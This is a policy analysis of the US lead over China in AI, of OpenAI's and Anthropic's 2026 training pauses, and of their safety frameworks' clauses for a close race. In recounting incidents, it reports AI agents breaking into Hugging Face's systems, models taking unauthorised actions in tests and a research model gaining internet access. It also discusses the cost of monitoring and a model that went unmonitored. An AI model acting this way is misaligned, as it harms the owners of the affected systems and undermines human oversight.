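Companies also compete for staff in ways that reward caution. In his November essay, Amodei says he asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI has had similar pressure from its own staff. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists several senior safety and ethics staff who had recently left, and cites Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom, who thought more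 researchers would leave if the company did not pause.

This pressure is real, but it probably works better for practices that take little time. A company can copy a rival's safety test in a few weeks and keep its place in the market. It would have more trouble keeping that place if it gave up six months, and antitrust law is an obstacle to companies agreeing to slow down together.

### What the companies did in 2026

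The best evidence of how developers would use a lead is what OpenAI and Anthropic did after the incidents of summer 2026. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic's models had taken unauthorised actions during tests.

| Step | Main reason | Known cost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic paused some training of unreleased models after the July incidents | Its models' unauthorised actions | Several weeks on the riskier training |
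| OpenAI paused some training in August | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that its new Astra model might be a critical cyber risk | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run |
| OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October | A research model had gained limited internet access | 11 days |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September | Poor results in alignment tests | A release planned for October |
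| Anthropic offered in November to delay a large training run and wait before using new models in research | To show support for its proposed legislation | Six weeks on one run, and 14 days for each new model |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the fullest account of the August pause. It says that better security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimates that the company's new monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20 per cent of what the monitored models use. That is a substantial continuing expense, and better evidence of commitment than the two-week pause. The announcement does not mention China.

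The pause was also narrow, covering reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on the latest models that OpenAI meant to release. Smaller training runs continued. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, less than four weeks after the announcement.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says the company's stricter requirements are slowing releases. The clearest example is GPT-6.1 Astra, which fell short of OpenAI's alignment standards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead, so customers seem to have waited only weeks longer for a new model.

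Withholding a model also slows a company's progress less than pausing its training, because the company can still use the model internally. In August Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2" that was better than its public models at many internal tasks. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used it heavily for coding and other work. Anthropic described this as routine research, not a safety measure. Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a company is withholding a model out of caution or using it to race ahead.

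On 14 August Anthropic said that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. OpenAI announced its pause four days later. At the start of September Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused some training, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that most of it had since resumed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, observes that the companies seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers left. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee she interviewed, called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of decisions made after each incident.

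OpenAI's leaders have come to a similar view. In September Altman told staff that the company might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a later company post in which Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman say that pausing had competitive disadvantages and that a company holding back alone can lose ground. They propose common capability thresholds that a developer could cross only after showing that its safeguards were adequate.

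Anthropic's November steps are different because no accident forced them. Amodei also writes that the company has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. His autumn essays mention China mainly as a limit on how far to slow down.

These decisions show that both companies will accept delays of several weeks when they see a danger in their own models. They are much weaker evidence that either would delay for six months because China was far enough behind. OpenAI's two pauses lasted less than four weeks in total, and the Chinese lag seems to have grown during the autumn anyway. The companies may have thought that a few weeks were enough to fix the problems. But if they wanted more time, China was still too far behind to stop them from taking it, while their American rivals were close enough to do so.

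## What happens if the lead shrinks

When OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in 2026, China was still several months behind. In their strategy papers, both companies write far more about preventing a close race than about what they would do in one. Yet the American lead could shrink in several ways, and in some cases it could shrink suddenly.

### Five ways to lose a lead

| What happens | How soon outsiders would notice | What stops working |
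|---|---|---|
| Chinese developers catch up gradually | Weeks or months after each release | The buffer, which leaves less and less time for caution |
| Thieves copy a leading model's weights | Perhaps never | The lead in models, until the next American release |
| A developer publishes a near-frontier open-weight model | The same day | Limits on who can use dangerous abilities |
| Washington relaxes its chip controls | At once, though better Chinese models would take months | Anthropic's plan to widen the lead |
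| A war or blockade stops Taiwanese chip production | Within hours | The growth of American compute, and OpenAI's data-centre exports |

Gradual catch-up is the most likely of these and the easiest to argue about. Lag estimates based on benchmarks can be off by months, so officials might spend six months disputing whether a six-month lead had shrunk to three.

The theft of a model could go undetected. In his 2025 ChinaTalk interview, Amodei said that distilled models share mannerisms with the originals, and he hoped researchers could develop a statistical test for this resemblance. Such a test might expose a stolen model if the thief offered it to the public, but not if an intelligence service kept it for its own use.

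Prevention therefore matters more than detection. Anthropic recommends that all developers whose models can automate AI research protect those models to roughly the fourth of RAND's five security levels, which should stop most routine operations by the best state hackers. Anthropic itself, however, promises only ambitious research into security.

A stolen model goes out of date, but a country with enough chips can make "model after model", as Amodei put it in an interview. He was less worried about Chinese companies renting chips from American cloud providers, because the providers can cut them off instantly. But the providers cannot take back a model that a customer has already trained.

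If a Chinese company released the weights of a model that could break into well-defended networks, criminals could run it too, and American companies would achieve little by restricting their own models. An American company could also give away the lead by releasing its model's weights. Amodei said he did not want a very powerful model to reach China, whether through release or theft.

Losing Taiwan's chips would badly hurt American developers but would not quickly put China ahead, because existing chips would keep working. On the projections of Huawei's output that Anthropic cites, a year without new Taiwanese chips would reduce America's advantage in compute from about seven to one to about six to one. This estimate assumes that the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 2.5 times a year and that Huawei is the only Chinese supplier. Chinese developers who rely on smuggled Nvidia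 chips would also lose their supply.

### What the developers say they would do

Anthropic describes a close race in its second scenario for 2028 but does not explain how the company would behave in one. All three of its requests to policymakers are meant to prevent such a race.

In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei said that if the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe. If the two countries were evenly matched, he said, "there are no options". By the same ratio, a six-month lead would allow about six weeks, which is how long Anthropic offered to delay one training run in November 2026.

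As GovAI explains, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework published in September 2023, required the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. The policy made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent.

Anthropic dropped the general promise to pause when it rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". In the policy, Anthropic argues that if one company paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this has not happened yet, so it dropped the promise in anticipation of such a race.

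The latest version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. Its promise to delay a "highly capable" model still lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead" over every competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic both released record-setting models in November, so Anthropic could hardly claim such a lead now, no matter how far behind China was. If a competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it but "will not necessarily delay".

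Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February, and two of the revisions affect these promises. In April it made clearer that it could still pause whenever it thought fit. In July it clarified that one of the two tests for a highly capable model, whether AI research has dramatically accelerated progress, requires overall progress to double. If AI tools make research much faster but other obstacles keep overall progress steady, the model does not pass that test, and the promise to delay does not apply on that ground.

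OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 2025, has a clause about safeguards instead of delay. It applies if another developer builds or releases a system with dangerous capabilities without comparable safeguards. Once OpenAI has rigorously confirmed this, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require", on three conditions:

- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
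- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's conditions for lowering its safeguards are weaker than they look. Once a dangerous ability is freely available, another poorly guarded model adds little to the total risk, so OpenAI could more easily justify lowering its safeguards as the world became more dangerous. Staying more protective than a rival is easy if the rival has published an open-weight model whose safeguards anyone can remove. The requirement to announce the change is more useful because it would at least warn governments and other companies.

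The clause may not last. OpenAI said in the framework that it expected to update it before any of its models reached "Critical" capability, the highest level. In August 2026, the company announced a rewrite (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, it rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity under the existing framework. It was still working on the new rules on 28 September, when it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

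Neither company says what size of lead would change its plan. Anthropic does not say how many months make a lead "significant", and its figure of 12 to 24 months is a target for policymakers. OpenAI's clause depends on how careful a rival is, regardless of the gap between them. Companies have a good reason to avoid a precise figure, because they cannot measure their rivals' unreleased models. But without one, outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had stopped delaying because its lead had gone or because the delay had become expensive. Anthropic could promise, for example, to keep delaying as long as an independent evaluator put its lead above three months.

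### The DeepSeek test

When DeepSeek's R1 made the gap look narrower in January 2025, Amodei concluded that export controls were "even more existentially important." In May 2026, Anthropic cited America's large lead in chips, and the chance to lock it in, as a reason to tighten the controls. Readers may fairly ask what evidence would count against this policy if a narrow gap and a wide one both support it.

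The best defence of supporting the same policy whether the gap is narrow or wide is that a policy should be judged by the difference it makes, and people can't infer that from the size of the gap. The policy could be worthwhile in both cases, because each extra month of lead is more valuable when the gap is narrow and the United States has more to protect when it is wide.

Amodei also estimated how fast training costs were falling. At that rate, a model as good as the previous year's leading American models should have cost a third to a quarter as much to train by early 2025. He judged DeepSeek's underlying model to be worse than those models by a factor of about two, so a training cost of about an eighth of theirs would be normal. A model as good as the American ones at a fiftieth of the cost would have been strong evidence against his account.

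DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 chips, which he guessed was within a factor of two or three of what the major American developers had. He also predicted, in a footnote, that export controls would make this gap "grow greatly" with the next generation of data centres. The gap did grow, and by late 2026 one estimate put a leading American developer's computing power at more than 36 times DeepSeek's, though much higher American spending probably explains part of the change.

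DeepSeek's lag in models, however, hardly changed, even as its disadvantage in chips grew roughly twelvefold or more. Amodei estimated in January 2025 that its model was seven to ten months behind, and CAISI estimated in spring 2026 that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind. Amodei had also expected that several companies would be able to produce good reasoning models only briefly, but several Chinese companies were still producing them in 2026.

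This is awkward for a strategy that relies on chips to produce a lead in models. Anthropic can respond that smuggling, rented data centres and distillation kept DeepSeek close. That may be true, but Anthropic could explain away almost any result like this unless it says in advance how much difference stopping them should make. If all three fell sharply and Chinese models were still within six months of American ones at the end of 2028, the explanation would fail. A Chinese model that matched the frontier using only Chinese chips and no distillation would be even stronger evidence against it.

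The safety argument needs a different test. If the lead grew to a year or more and American developers still slowed down for only a few weeks at a time, the controls would have widened the lead without producing the caution Amodei wants them to make possible.

A delay in powerful AI could also weaken the case for the strategy. Amodei told ChinaTalk that Chinese chipmakers would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years, but he thought this almost irrelevant because the critical period would come in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest. If powerful AI has not arrived by 2030, his reasoning will give less support to controls that encourage China to build a rival chip industry.

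### Choices at near-parity

If Chinese models drew nearly level, American companies could speed up. They already have the chips, and could move some from serving customers to research. In the longer run they would need more power stations and data centres, which are worth planning early because they take years to build. Amodei expected to need "some amount of acceleration" but warned that it leaves less time to be careful. Acceleration also might not restore the lead for long, since Chinese developers would learn from the faster American progress.

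Relaxing safeguards is the most tempting choice because a company can simply decide to do it. The gain would probably be small. Switching off OpenAI's new monitoring would free only about a sixth of the computing power that the monitoring and the monitored work now use together. Skipping safeguards can also cause delays. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because the company had underestimated what the model could do. The breach was one reason for OpenAI's August pause. A company can prepare by deciding now which safeguards it would keep regardless of what its competitors did.

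Sabotage, which the theory of MAIM treats as a deterrent, is a choice for governments. Their hackers would have to get into a rival's networks long before a crisis, and their leaders would have to accept the risk of retaliation. The United States has most of the world's AI chips, so it would have more to lose in an exchange of attacks. Disabling one data centre might also do little to restore the American lead, because China has many developers near the frontier.

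China would be easier to persuade to accept a mutual limit if it had nearly caught up, because the limit would no longer lock it into second place. The two sides would need common tests, inspections and an agreed definition of what to limit. In 2025 Amodei thought two superpowers would pause only if they had compelling evidence that AI threatened every country, and he told supporters of a pause that producing this evidence should be their "number one task". He thought smaller agreements were well worth having because they might make things 10 per cent safer.

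Governments could develop inspection methods and settle how the new incident hotline works before they are ready for a treaty. If they waited for near-parity and then negotiated for a year, the length of tasks that AI can complete would double more than three times during the talks, at the pace METR reported in November 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports pacing through joint action by companies, government measures and international collaboration, but leaves detailed proposals for later.

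Some cooperation is possible without a treaty. For example, Amodei said he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods. Using these methods could make a close rival less dangerous, although methods that make a model more reliable also make it more useful to that rival.

Defence is the easiest of these choices to start early, and it is useful whether the lead grows or shrinks. OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give an advantage to people who protect computer systems. It wants governments to require that AI developers, the companies that host and sell their models, and users each secure the systems they control. It also wants funding to fix old problems such as insecure software and neglected maintenance.

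Even a short lead can bring lasting benefits if defenders use it. A hospital that fixes a software flaw during a three-month lead is still protected against attacks on that flaw after Chinese models catch up, and against criminals using open-weight models. But many organisations are slow to install fixes, and some flaws will remain undiscovered. Better cybersecurity would also do little for people whose own government uses AI to repress them.
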